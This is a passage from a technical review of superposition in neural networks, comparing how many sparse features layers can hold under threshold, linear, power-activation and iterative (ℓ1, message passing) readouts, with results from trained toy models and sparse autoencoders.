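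The comparison can be extended to layers that really are noisy. With directions of length 1, noise of variance σ² in each hidden unit adds σ² to the variance of every reading. The interference already contributes k/m, which is also the signal variance in each hidden unit. The total noise in a reading is therefore 1 + 1/SNR times the interference alone, and the required width rises by the same factor. In the limit of very sparse features, the readout stores

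0.72 × SNR/(1 + SNR)

bits per dimension. The best possible figure is 0.72 × log(1 + SNR), which is the formula for B written with a natural logarithm.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Best possible bits per dimension | Threshold readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| No noise | Unlimited | 0.72 |

In a very noisy layer, a simple threshold readout is nearly as good as any decoder, because interference is small compared with the noise and tracing its source would help little. As the noise decreases, a better decoder could use the extra precision, but a threshold readout can't. At a fixed noise level, the number of on/off features the layer can hold therefore scales as m/(p log 1/p) for every decoder, with a constant that depends on the noise and the decoder.

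### Limits that count weights

Some papers give a limit of about m² features that a layer of width m can compute with, whatever p is. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study networks whose inputs are on/off features in superposition and which compute logical functions of them, such as whether two particular features are both on. They suggest that a network can store and compute with roughly m² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, and describe this as the information-theoretic limit.

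The number of features a layer can compute is limited because the weights have to specify which function the network computes. A map between two layers of width m has m² weights. Suppose it computes n outputs from n input features, each output is the AND of two inputs, and the directions of all the features are fixed in advance. Choosing the pair for each output takes about log₂(n²/2) bits, so the weights must hold about n log₂(n²/2) bits in total. With a width of 1,000 and 8 usable bits per weight, they hold 8 million bits, enough to specify about 230,000 outputs. Shi and colleagues list a limit of this kind, due to Adler and Shavit, in which the number of computed features is at most of order m²/log m.

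This argument limits how many choices the weights can encode, not how many outputs the network can have. Hänni and colleagues show that a single layer can compute the AND of every pair among n features if each feature has its own input and only a fixed number are active at once. The number of neurons it needs grows only as a power of log n. There are far more pairs than weights, but the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute, because the task is always to compute all of them.

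For arbitrary sparse circuits, their construction handles only about m^1.5 features per layer, rather than m², again ignoring logarithmic factors. It also has to alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, because interference would otherwise build up from one step to the next.

The number of weights doesn't limit the bottleneck model in the same way, because its matrix W has mn entries and gains m more with every new feature. The model only has to return each feature to its own output, so its weights don't have to store a choice among functions. In a deeper network, both limits can apply to the same layer, and the sparsity determines which is lower. At a width of m = 1,000, m/(p log 1/p) reaches m² when p is about 0.0001. If features are rarer than that, the layer could hold more of them than the next set of weights could use in arbitrary combinations.

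## What a one-step readout gives up

A threshold readout extracts less than one bit per dimension from a noiseless layer because it computes each output from only one reading, wᵢ·h. All n readings come from the same hidden vector, so a decoder that uses them together can work out where the interference comes from and subtract it.

### Subtracting the interference

The three directions at 120 degrees show the difference. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active with values 1 and 0.5. Each pair of directions has an overlap of −1/2, so the three readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. A ReLU readout with no bias returns (0.75, 0, 0). It misses feature 2 because the interference from feature 1 cancels it exactly. No other function of that reading alone could recover feature 2, since the reading is also 0 when no features are active.

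A joint decoder can start from the same estimate and correct it. The estimate (0.75, 0, 0) corresponds to the hidden vector 0.75w₁, which differs from h. The readings of the difference are 0, 0.375 and −0.375. Adding these to the estimate and replacing negative values with zero gives (0.75, 0.375, 0). Another round gives (0.94, 0.375, 0), and the next gives (0.94, 0.47, 0). The errors shrink by a factor of four every two rounds, so the estimates converge to the true values.

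The interference on feature 2 was never random. It acted as noise only because a single reading was compatible with many different inputs.

### How much a better activation could help

Cowsik and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can help to replace the ReLU with another function of each reading.

After rescaling, the reading of an active feature is y = v + ν, where v is its value and ν is the interference, which they treat as Gaussian with variance σ². The best estimate of v from y alone is the average of v given y, and its mean squared error is the variance of v given y. If v is spread evenly over 0 to 1, then for a given y it follows a Gaussian distribution centred on y with variance σ², cut off at 0 and 1. Unless y is near one of the ends, the variance of this distribution is at least a fixed fraction of σ². The Welch bound keeps σ² at about pn/(3m) or more when n is much larger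 than m. Since each feature is active with probability p,

loss per feature ≥ C p²n/m

for some constant C.

The bound holds even if the decoder receives a perfect list of the active features. It therefore covers activation functions that select among the readings, such as one that keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers have tried several such functions in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to extract features from a language model's activations. Cowsik and colleagues argue that these functions can't solve the main problem, because most of the error comes from estimating the active features' values, not from identifying which features are active.

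The ReLU loss is larger than this bound by a factor of order log(1/p), so a different activation could at most remove the logarithm. A simple activation does this if the interference is weak enough. It outputs zero below a cut-off and the unshifted reading above it, so the bias no longer shifts values above the cut-off.

The capacity still contains the logarithm, however, because the cut-off must still be about σ√(2 log(1/p)) to silence the inactive outputs, and active values below it are lost. For very rare features, repeating the earlier calculation with this activation gives an optimum of about 0.81m/(p log(1/p)) held features, compared with 0.77m/(p log(1/p)) for the ReLU. The total reduction in error is about a fifth larger.

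The gain can be larger when the accuracy requirement is strict, but it is still limited. With m = 100 and p = 0.01, the estimate for a ReLU readout at R² = 0.99 was about 140 features. Even with a perfect list of active features, interference alone would reach the permitted error of 1 per cent of the variance at about 200 features.

### Decoders that use the whole hidden vector

ℓ1 minimization has no such floor, because its error is exactly zero once the width exceeds its threshold. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* gives a formula for the threshold that also applies when p is not extremely small. For nonnegative inputs, random directions and p = 0.01, it allows about 19 features per dimension. In 100 dimensions that is about 1,900 features, although the formula is exact only for large layers.

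By the earlier estimates, a ReLU readout of the same width reaches R² = 0.9 for only about 530 features. It can hold about as many features as ℓ1 minimization only if it leaves around half of their variance unexplained. The one-step readout is therefore less accurate, but the capacity of both decoders scales as m/(p log(1/p)) as features get rarer.

This accuracy requires more computation. ℓ1 minimization requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, separately for every hidden vector. In 2009, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari gave the example of a million-pixel image, for which the program could have tens of thousands of constraints and millions of variables. Standard software took minutes or hours on the largest problems.

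Their alternative, approximate message passing, repeats a cheap calculation:

xₜ₊₁ = ReLU(xₜ + Wᵀzₜ − θₜ)

zₜ = h − Wxₜ + (aₜ/m) zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the estimate after t rounds, θₜ is a threshold, and aₜ is the number of nonzero entries in xₜ. The vector zₜ is the part of h that the estimate doesn't yet explain, plus a correction. The algorithm starts from x₀ = 0 and z₀ = h, so the first round gives

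x₁ = ReLU(Wᵀh − θ₀),

which is a ReLU readout with the bias −θ₀. A one-step readout is therefore this algorithm stopped after one round.

In the first round, the interference on each reading has variance ‖x‖²/m. By the second round, the first estimate x₁ already contains most of the signal, so the variance drops to about ‖x − x₁‖²/m. With less interference, the threshold can be lower, which distorts the active values less and makes the next estimate more accurate. A formula called state evolution gives the mean squared error of each round from that of the round before.

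When the width is above the threshold, each round multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor below 1. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, with p = 0.01 and θₜ set to 1.7 times the current noise width, the formula for this factor gives 0.52, so ten rounds remove more than 99.8 per cent of the error. If the width is too small, the error stops falling before it reaches zero.

According to state evolution, the threshold doesn't depend on how the active values are distributed. The constant for a ReLU readout does, because that readout permanently loses weak activations that iterative decoding can recover in later rounds.

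The correction term in the formula for zₜ is essential in large problems, although the triangle example converged without it. Without the correction, the errors in different entries of the estimate become strongly dependent after the first round, and state evolution no longer describes them. Even with the best tuning, the uncorrected algorithm recovers considerably fewer features than ℓ1 minimization. In simulations on vectors of 1,000 entries, the corrected algorithm succeeded and failed in the same regions as ℓ1 minimization. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) proved that state evolution is correct for Gaussian random matrices in the limit of large size.

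Each round multiplies one vector by W and another by Wᵀ, which takes up to 2mn multiplications. A ReLU readout takes mn, so ten rounds take up to about 20 times as many. This is practical for a researcher analysing stored activations, but harder for the network itself, because the next layer can apply only one linear map and one activation to h. Running ten rounds inside the network would take many extra layers, some with a unit for every feature.

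Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish between representing features linearly and making them linearly accessible. A layer can contain enough information to recover every feature even if the next layer can't read most of them accurately.

### The gap in sparse autoencoders

A standard sparse autoencoder reads features in one step, with a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder can't match optimal sparse recovery in settings where compressed sensing guarantees a unique solution. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by applying one fixed formula to all inputs instead of solving the problem separately for each one.

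*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) measures the gap by comparing sparse autoencoders with FISTA, an iterative method for ℓ1 problems, at different ratios of width to number of features. It scores recovery with MCC, whose maximum is 1. FISTA's score rises sharply to nearly 1 once the width passes a threshold consistent with 2k log(n/k), the same constant as in the theory. The sparse autoencoders' scores stay between 0.2 and 0.5 however wide the layer is.

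Only part of this difference comes from the one-step encoder. A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the feature directions, and it may learn them badly. When the experimenters kept a sparse autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with FISTA, this still did worse than a version of FISTA that learned its own directions. The bottleneck model doesn't have this problem, because its readout and encoder share the same matrix.

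### Linear readouts

Removing the cut-off leaves a linear readout, whose capacity depends heavily on the criterion. For average error, it does no better than keeping m features and dropping the rest, so with 2,000 features in 100 dimensions it leaves 95 per cent of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues show that reading along the feature directions without rescaling gives 20 times as much error when the directions are evenly spread. The error is then 19 times the variance, so always guessing the average would be far better.

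A feature's reading direction can differ from the feature's own direction. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are 60 degrees apart in a plane. If each feature's reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, a linear readout recovers both values exactly. But this method can remove all interference only when there are at most m features.

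Garg and colleagues use a different criterion, which does allow superposition. It requires every output to be within ε of the true value, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε below 1/2, they prove that the smallest sufficient width lies between

order (k²/log k) log(n/k) and order k² log n.

The lower bound requires k to be at most of order n^(1/3). Its proof follows the same steps as the proof of their bound for on/off features, and it allows separate reading directions.

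The upper bound comes from choosing directions so that no two overlap by more than ε/k, which keeps the total interference from k active features to at most ε. Random directions whose entries are all ±1/√m achieve this when m, the number of dimensions, is about 4k² log n/ε².

To find the capacity at fixed p, set k = pn. The construction then works as long as

n√(log n) ≤ ε√m/(2p).

At p = 0.001 and ε = 1/2, the construction holds about 2,800 features in 1,000 dimensions. The number of features grows more slowly than the width, so beyond about 7,000 dimensions it holds fewer features than dimensions. Where the lower bound applies, no construction can hold more than order √m/p features, up to logarithmic factors.

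When features are rare, a small error on every output can also be large relative to the variance of the features. Take a million on/off features, ten of them active at a time, with ε = 0.1. The construction needs about 553,000 dimensions. The mean squared interference on a reading is then about k/m, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the variance of a single feature is about 10⁻⁵, so R² is negative even though every output is within 0.1 of the truth. A cut-off at 1/2 would remove all the remaining error on inactive features, which is why the nonlinearity matters so much for average error.

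### Power activations

In the model of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, an odd power q replaces the ReLU and bias. Small readings shrink much more than large ones, so the power partly does the work of a cut-off. The question is how much such a network can reduce the total squared error compared with always outputting zero. For large enough m and n > m^q, they prove that the largest possible reduction lies between

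C₁ × min(p m^q, m p^(1/q)) and C₂ × p m^q,

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on q and the distribution of the active values. A linear readout achieves only order pm, no more than a network without overlapping directions.

The upper bound follows from expanding the power. When q = 3, the cube of wᵢ·h is a weighted sum of products of three hidden units, such as h₁³ or h₁h₂h₅. There are m³ such products, counting different orderings separately, so the readout is equivalent to a linear readout from a layer of width m³. A linear readout removes at most one feature's worth of error per dimension. In general, then, the network can usefully hold at most on the order of m^q features, however rare they are.

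The lower bound shows that networks can reach this ceiling, up to a constant, when p is below m^(−q). At that sparsity, fewer than one of the m^q held features is active on average, so active features rarely interfere with one another. The remaining error is on the inactive outputs, where a single active feature produces a reading of about 1/√m. Raising that reading to the power q gives a squared error of about m^(−q) per output, which adds up to roughly the size of the signal when the network holds m^q features.

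A ReLU readout doesn't have this ceiling. Its bias can turn small readings into exact zeros, so the number of features it can hold may grow exponentially with m if only one is active at a time.

When p is above m^(−q), several held features are often active together. With N features held, the interference has a variance of about pN/m, and raising the interference to the qth power gives a squared error of about (pN/m)^q on each inactive output. This error must be at most of order p, or it outweighs the benefit from active features. The largest N is therefore about m/p^(1−1/q), the second expression in the lower bound. For the cube, this is m/p^(2/3), which eventually falls well below m/(p log(1/p)) as p decreases.

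The two bounds don't meet in this range. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove a separate limit of order m for Gaussian values and others with similarly well-behaved distributions, but even with that limit, a gap remains between m p^(1/q) and the smaller of p m^q and m. Ignoring constants, the bounds for the cube at a width of 1,000 differ most near p = 10⁻⁶, by a factor of 100. At p = 0.01, they differ by a factor of about 4.6.

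Their proof of the limit of order m doesn't use the form of the activation, and it extends to any function of h. The number of features is therefore at most of order m/p for average error too, which matches the limit that information dimension sets for exact recovery.

They also optimized W numerically for the cube, with n = 6,000 and widths of 10 and 15. For small p, the reduction grew in proportion to p, as the theorem predicts. For larger p, the results were inconclusive about whether it follows the lower bound's p^(1/3) scaling.

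The reductions in these experiments had to be small. A layer of width 10 has 220 distinct products of three hidden units, and a layer of width 15 has 680. By the argument for the upper bound, the networks could remove at most 3.7 per cent of the total error at width 10 and 11 per cent at width 15.

The experiments are also a weak test of the construction behind the lower bound. When the width m is a power of two, the construction uses finite fields to arrange m^q directions with overlaps of at most (2q − 2)/√m. For m³ directions this limit is 4/√m, which is below 1 only when m is above 16. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that training would find such an elaborate arrangement.

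### The decoders compared

The table omits constants except where it gives a number. For the power activation, it assumes that p is above m^(−q). The capacities for ℓ1 methods are the leading terms for small p.

| Decoder | Criterion | Width needed | Capacity at fixed p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average error close to zero | About n | About m | Proved |
| Linear | Every output within ε, for every input with at most k active | k², up to logarithms | √m/p, up to logarithms | Proved |
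| ReLU | Lowest average error | k log(1/p) | m/(p log(1/p)) | Approximate |
| ReLU, on/off features | All outputs correct on nearly all random inputs | k log n | m/(p log n) | Proved |
| ReLU, on/off features | All outputs correct on every input with at most k active | k², up to logarithms | √m/p, up to logarithms | Proved |
| Best function of each reading | Lowest average error | k log(1/p) | m/(p log(1/p)) | Approximate |
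| Odd power q | Fixed share of variance explained | At most k/p^(1/q) | At least m/p^(1−1/q), at most the smaller of m^q and m/p | Proved, with a gap |
| One-step sparse autoencoder | Nearly perfect recovery score | Not reached at any width tested | None found | Measured |
| FISTA | Nearly perfect recovery score | About 2k log(n/k) | m/(2p log(1/p)) | Measured |
| ℓ1 minimization or message passing | Exact values on nearly all random inputs | 2k log(n/m) | m/(2p log(1/p)) | Proved for large random W |
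| Any decoder, unlimited precision | Exact continuous values on nearly all random inputs | k | m/p | Proved |

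## What trained toy models show

The estimate for a ReLU readout uses approximations, so only experiments can show whether trained networks match it. The earliest experiments produced a pattern that the estimate doesn't predict.

### Plateaus at simple fractions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 400 equally frequent and equally important features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, at many activation probabilities. They plotted m/‖W‖², the number of dimensions per feature. This number falls as features become rarer, but it stays close to 1 over one range of sparsity and close to 1/2 over another, where the features form antipodal pairs. Network size hardly affects it as long as n is much larger than m, so doubling the width doubles the number of features the network represents.

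Elhage and colleagues found more plateaus when they plotted the dimensionality of each feature separately. The points clustered on a few lines, each corresponding to a regular shape. A line at zero contained the features that the network had dropped.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
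| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.50 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

None of these shapes needs more than three dimensions, although the network has 30. Those 30 dimensions hold many small groups of features at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps because interference from many features at once could be especially harmful. The plot has no line at 3/5, the score each of five features would get if they shared three dimensions equally. Five features in three dimensions instead form a triangle, whose features score 2/3 each, and an antipodal pair, whose features score 1/2 each, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

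The formula m/(p log(1/p)) is too high to match any of these plateaus, whatever the value of p. Its minimum is e, or about 2.72, features per dimension, at p = 1/e (about 0.37), where p log(1/p) is largest, and all five shapes hold fewer than that. The formula assumes that many features interfere with each output, but in these arrangements only a few do.

Ivanov and colleagues explain why the scores are simple fractions. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equal features, covering 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 activation probabilities from 1 to 0.01, with two random starts for each combination. The feature dimensionalities in a network added up to nearly m, the largest possible total, but fell slightly further short when features were rare. They prove that if the total is exactly m, the features divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and each group covers its subspace evenly.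 When c features of equal length share d dimensions this way, each has a score of d/c.

The theorem doesn't determine which groups form. Spreading all 1,024 features evenly over every dimension would also give the maximum total, with each feature scoring m/1,024. Getting close to the maximum is also easy in narrow networks. Random directions of equal length would reach more than 98 per cent of it at a width of 16, but only 67 per cent at a width of 512.

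With many features per dimension, plateaus would be hard to see even if small groups persisted. Going from 28 to 29 features per dimension changes each score by less than 4 per cent, whereas going from an antipodal pair to a pentagon changes it by 20 per cent.

### Uniform weights in large networks

Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with 128 to 8,192 features over a range of values of p and m/n. Their networks use separate matrices for compressing and reading. The product of the two matrices gives the weight from every feature to every output, so its diagonal contains the gains and the other entries in each row produce the interference.

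As n grew, the features became statistically alike. In the 512-feature network discussed earlier, the gains and the biases each had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Smaller networks were less regular, especially when p and m/n were both small. By 8,192 features, the strength of interference was also nearly identical for every output.

To check whether the interference was close to Gaussian, Cowsik and colleagues calculated the following ratio for each row i and took the largest value:

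Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

W is the product of the two matrices. The ratio is 1 if a single weight causes all the interference. If all the weights have the same size, it is about 0.09 for 128 features and 0.01 for 8,192. In the trained networks, the ratio fell towards zero as n increased, so no small set of features dominated the interference on any output.

If this description is right, the loss depends only on the gain, the bias and the strength of the interference, so the exact weights shouldn't matter. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by constructing weights from a table of 1s and −1s to minimize interference, then numerically optimizing only the gain and bias. For representative values of p, the loss was essentially the same as in trained networks at each ratio of m to n, even though the constructed weights form a regular pattern like a Persian rug and the trained ones look like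 noise.

This is good evidence that training finds the best solution among those that treat all features alike, but it doesn't show that treating them alike is best.

### Held and dropped features

In narrow networks, the best solution appears to treat identical features differently. Guo and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 equal features, of which 50 were active on average (p = 0.005). Active values were spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each network used the same matrix to compress the features and read them out. Each network trained for 30,000 steps, with 10,000 new inputs per step.

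Every feature began with a random direction of length 1. In narrow networks, training shortened some directions almost to nothing and left the others with lengths of order 1. The distribution of lengths therefore had two peaks, even though the data did not favor any feature. Within each group, the lengths were nearly equal, and so were the biases. In wide networks, the distribution had a single peak, and every direction had appreciable length. Guo and colleagues define the measured critical width as the smallest width at which only one peak remains.

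A dropped feature had a full-length direction at the start of training, and training removed it, so its absence doesn't mean that the network failed to discover it.

As the width increases, the share of features held, r/n, rises continuously until it reaches 1. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt change in their smallest network, which has two features and one dimension. At a certain sparsity, the losses of two arrangements cross, and the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. These results are compatible because the large network still either holds or drops each feature, but the number held can change by one at a time, so the share looks smooth.

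The number of features held is always greater than the width m, so even the narrowest networks use superposition. At fixed p, the number of features per dimension rises with m below the critical width and peaks around the transition. It would stay constant below the critical width if the number of features held scaled as m/(p log(1/p)).

Guo and colleagues note that a constant ratio requires log(n/k) to be much larger than 1, which experiments can't achieve. Here it is 5.3. The small number of active features probably contributes too. At 20 features per dimension, a network of width 20 would hold 400 features, of which only two would be active on average. The interference would then vary greatly between inputs and be far from Gaussian. Guo and colleagues' full calculation, which accounts for the varying number of active features, predicts the measured r well.

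The loss also followed the predicted pattern. It grew roughly in proportion to k in a network below the critical width, and roughly as k², apart from a logarithmic correction, in one above it.

### The measured critical width

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment for different values of k and mapped r/n against k and m. The boundary between partial and full representation lies close to where their full approximation predicts. When they divided m by k log(n/k), the transitions for different values of k lined up.

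For k = 50 and n = 10,000, the leading estimate k log(n/k) is about 265. Guo and colleagues report that their networks of width 350 and above are in the full phase, so the critical width is at most about a third higher than this estimate. They don't give a precise measured value because they use the maps only to find how the critical width changes.

The theory predicts an excess of that size. The leading estimate assumes a small bias, but the bias isn't small near the transition. Restoring the cut-off in the limit of very rare features changes the constant from 1 to 0.77 and raises the estimate to about 345. Minimizing Guo and colleagues' approximation numerically at this k and n, without assuming a small bias, gives about 340.

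By coincidence, the leading formula for ℓ1 minimization also gives a threshold of about 340 dimensions for the same k and n, but ℓ1 minimization is far more accurate just above its threshold.

### Can the experiments detect the logarithm?

These results support the proportionality to k much more strongly than they support the factor log(n/k), which changes slowly. The table compares the leading estimate with 5.9k for the numbers of active features in the runs on equal features that Guo and colleagues describe individually for n = 10,000. The constant 5.9 keeps the two estimates as close as possible over this range.

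| Active features, k | log(n/k) | k log(n/k) | 5.9k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 | 59 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 103 | 94 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 124 | 118 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 265 | 295 |
| 64 | 5.1 | 323 | 378 |

The two estimates never differ by more than about 17 per cent, which would be hard to detect without locating the critical width precisely. Extending the range of k helps only slowly, because log(n/k) halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, when k grows from 1 to 100.

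The number of active features also varies proportionally more from input to input when k is small, by about 32 per cent when the average is 10, compared with 12 per cent when it is 64. Greater variation raises the critical width, so networks with small k should need more dimensions per active feature, which could be mistaken for the effect of the logarithm.

Changing n while keeping k fixed would test the logarithm more cleanly. Going from 1,000 features to 65,536 at k = 50 should multiply the critical width by about 2.4 if the logarithm belongs in the formula, and leave it unchanged otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained networks with n ranging between these two sizes, but their maps of the critical width all use n = 10,000.

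The loss provides some further support for the logarithm, though the derivation is still the main reason to believe in it. Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions must have the same length, and extrapolated its loss to infinitely many features at fixed p. After they divided the width by k log(n/k) and the loss by p, the curves for different p agreed well at small widths, and they approached the predicted limit as p decreased.

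### Why the earlier picture missed the partial phase

Cowsik and colleagues analysed large networks on the assumption that every feature has a direction. Under that assumption, a narrower network holds the same features with more interference, and the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. Guo and colleagues' results indicate that this description applies only above the critical width. Below it, extra width mainly lets the network hold more features, and the loss falls more slowly than 1/m.

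The match between trained and constructed weights doesn't rule out a partial phase, because dropping features changes the loss only slightly. According to Guo and colleagues' approximation, for n = 10,000 and k = 50 at half the critical width, the best partial representation has a loss less than 10 per cent lower than the best arrangement that treats all features alike. A difference that small is easy to miss on a graph that covers all widths.

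Guo and colleagues also trained networks with random directions, where only a shared length and a shared bias could change. These networks can't drop individual features, yet their loss curves bend much like those of ordinary networks, so a bend in the loss is poor evidence of a transition. The two separate groups in the trained weights are the convincing evidence.

Cowsik and colleagues report that the gains became more uniform as n increased for every combination of p and m/n on their maps. This still conflicts with the predicted partial phase, in which some features are dropped. Dropped features have gains near zero, so the gains in this phase should stay very different however large n is. At p = 0.05, the leading formula puts the boundary of this phase at m/n = 0.15, so the phase should cover a noticeable part of such a map.

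The training procedures could explain the difference. Cowsik and colleagues stopped training when the average loss over the latest 100 batches was no lower than the average over the previous 100. If the loss is improving slowly, random variation between batches can trigger this rule. Training might therefore stop while all the features still have directions, even if dropping some would eventually reduce the loss. Using two separate matrices could also matter. Training both designs with the same stopping rule would show which explanation is right.

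### Finite networks and imperfect training

Above the critical width, Guo and colleagues' networks had a slightly lower loss than predicted because they were finite in size. Training makes large positive interference rarer than it would be under a Gaussian distribution, but this effect disappears as m/n tends to zero. When Guo and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a distribution reconstructed from the measured overlaps, the calculated loss matched the trained networks' loss. The rest of the approximation, including the assumption that interference is independent of the signal, therefore seems to cause little error.

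A trained network shows only the solution gradient descent found, which may not be the best one. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimize than networks with three. To get clean results, they had to train each one several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. One run of a very small network is therefore weak evidence about its capacity.

The larger networks gave more consistent results. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random starts, and the variation in both the loss and r/n was too small to see in their graphs. Training for up to 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 didn't change the results. This consistency doesn't prove the solutions are optimal, because all the runs started with directions of length 1 and could have missed the same better solution.

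The best bias for a dropped feature is the feature's average value, which is 0.005 in these networks, but training usually leaves the bias negative. The output is then zero for every input, and a small change in the bias doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. The negative bias accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the error on a dropped feature.

The same mechanism could have a larger effect on the count. Once a feature's vector has shrunk to almost zero and its bias is negative, its own output no longer contributes a gradient that would lengthen the vector. If training dropped too many features early, the network might never recover them. However, the measured r is close to the number that minimizes the theoretical loss, which suggests that few features are lost this way.

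### How the choice of measure changes the count

Even with perfect training, the number of features depends on how it is measured. The circle of twelve short directions holds two features by the squared norm and twelve by the participation ratio. The two measures differ more at the dense end of Elhage and colleagues' experiment, where all 400 features are always active. The squared norm there is 30, while the participation ratio is about 380 if the directions are random.

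Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count based on entropy. If qᵢ is feature i's share of some total, such as the squared norm, the count is

F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ).

When all the shares are equal, F is the number of features. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. F is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to small shares. The participation ratio is also a Hill number, but it gives small shares less weight than F does.

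The measures can give very different counts for a partial representation if the dropped features keep some length. Suppose a network has 100 directions of length 1 and 9,900 shorter ones. The table shows the count from each measure for two lengths of the shorter directions.

| Length of the short directions | Squared norm | Participation ratio | Entropy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 102 | 111 |
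| 0.1 | 199 | 392 | 1,967 |

The measures nearly agree when the short directions have a length of 0.01, but differ by a factor of ten at 0.1, because there are so many short directions that they contribute half of the squared norm. A single count from weights is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of lengths, so Guo and colleagues' two peaks are more informative than r alone.

To test the entropy count, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Each feature's weight in the loss was 0.7 times that of the one before. When computed from the networks' true weights, the squared norm and the entropy count both had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values for superposition. This shows that the measures rise and fall together, but the correlation would be just as high if one were always twice the other.

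In a real network the feature directions are unknown, so Bereska and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden vectors of each toy network. They calculated the shares from how strongly each autoencoder feature was active. The entropy count still correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. The squared norm of the autoencoder's weights failed, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension when the expected values were 1 to 4. Bereska and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which changes the sizes of the weights.

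The entropy count also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for comparing networks under identical settings, not for finding an absolute number of features. The correlation was lower for toy networks that were too small or too large to train reliably.

The sum of the feature dimensionalities is close to the bottleneck width m whether or not a trained network drops features, so it can't be used to detect dropped features. At p = 0.1, the leading formula gives a critical width of roughly 240 for the 1,024 features in Ivanov and colleagues' experiment. Their widths ranged from 16 to 512, so the runs probably include both networks that drop features and networks that represent all of them. A network that drops features therefore spreads the ones it keeps over all m dimensions.

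## Unequal features and estimates for language models

The theory so far mostly treats all features as equally frequent, but in real text some are far more common than others. A standard way to model this is a power law, in which the activation probability of the i-th most frequent feature is

pᵢ = A i^(−α).

The constant A sets the average number of active features k, and the exponent α sets how unequal the frequencies are. At α = 0 all features are equally frequent, and at α = 1 the hundredth most frequent feature is 1/100 as frequent as the most frequent one.

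### Which features a narrow network drops

Guo and colleagues trained networks on such data, mainly with 10,000 features and k = 10. For moderate α, narrow networks still held some features and dropped the rest, mostly the rare ones. Wider networks held more of the rare features. The critical width rose with α.

A rare feature costs nearly as much to hold as a common one but brings less benefit. When a held feature is inactive, its output still leaks a little interference, and this happens on almost every input however rare the feature is. The benefit of holding the feature, by contrast, is proportional to its activation probability. We can repeat the earlier calculation for unequal features, with one bias for all held features and values spread evenly between 0 and 2. The critical width becomes

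m* ≈ k log(n/k) + (k/2)(p̄/p_min − 1),

where p̄ = k/n is the average activation probability and p_min is the smallest. With 10,000 features and k = 10, this gives 69 dimensions for equal features, 74 for α = 0.5 and 95 for α = 0.9. These figures are rough, because the formula still assumes a small bias. They may also overstate the rise, since a trained network can reduce the leak by giving rare features a more negative bias.

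The division into two groups is clear only for α up to about 1. At α = 2, the lengths of the directions change gradually with rank, so there is no sharp critical width. Because no activation probability can exceed 1, α must stay below 0.70 with 10,000 features and k = 50. Guo and colleagues therefore had to lower k to 1 to test steeper power laws.

As feature frequencies become more unequal, the critical width rises but the loss falls. Below the critical width, the loss falls because the network drops the features that matter least. In the example with α = 0.5, the rarer half of the features accounts for only about 30 per cent of all activations, and with α = 0.9 for about 11 per cent. But the loss also falls in networks that hold every feature. The approximation for equal features can't explain this, because it gives every feature the same amount of interference.

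### How frequent features get more space

To explain the lower loss, Guo and colleagues measure each feature's share of the hidden dimensions with its leverage score:

hᵢ = ŵᵢᵀ(ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹ŵᵢ.

Here ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the columns of Ŵ are the scaled directions of all held features. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a dropped feature scores 0. The scores add up to m if the directions span the whole hidden space.

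The leverage score is never lower than the feature dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues use, but it can be higher. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane each have a leverage score of 1, because two features share two dimensions. Each has a feature dimensionality of 0.8, because they overlap.

When n is much larger than m, the leverage score also determines how much interference a feature receives:

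Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ·ŵⱼ)² ≈ 1/hᵢ − 1.

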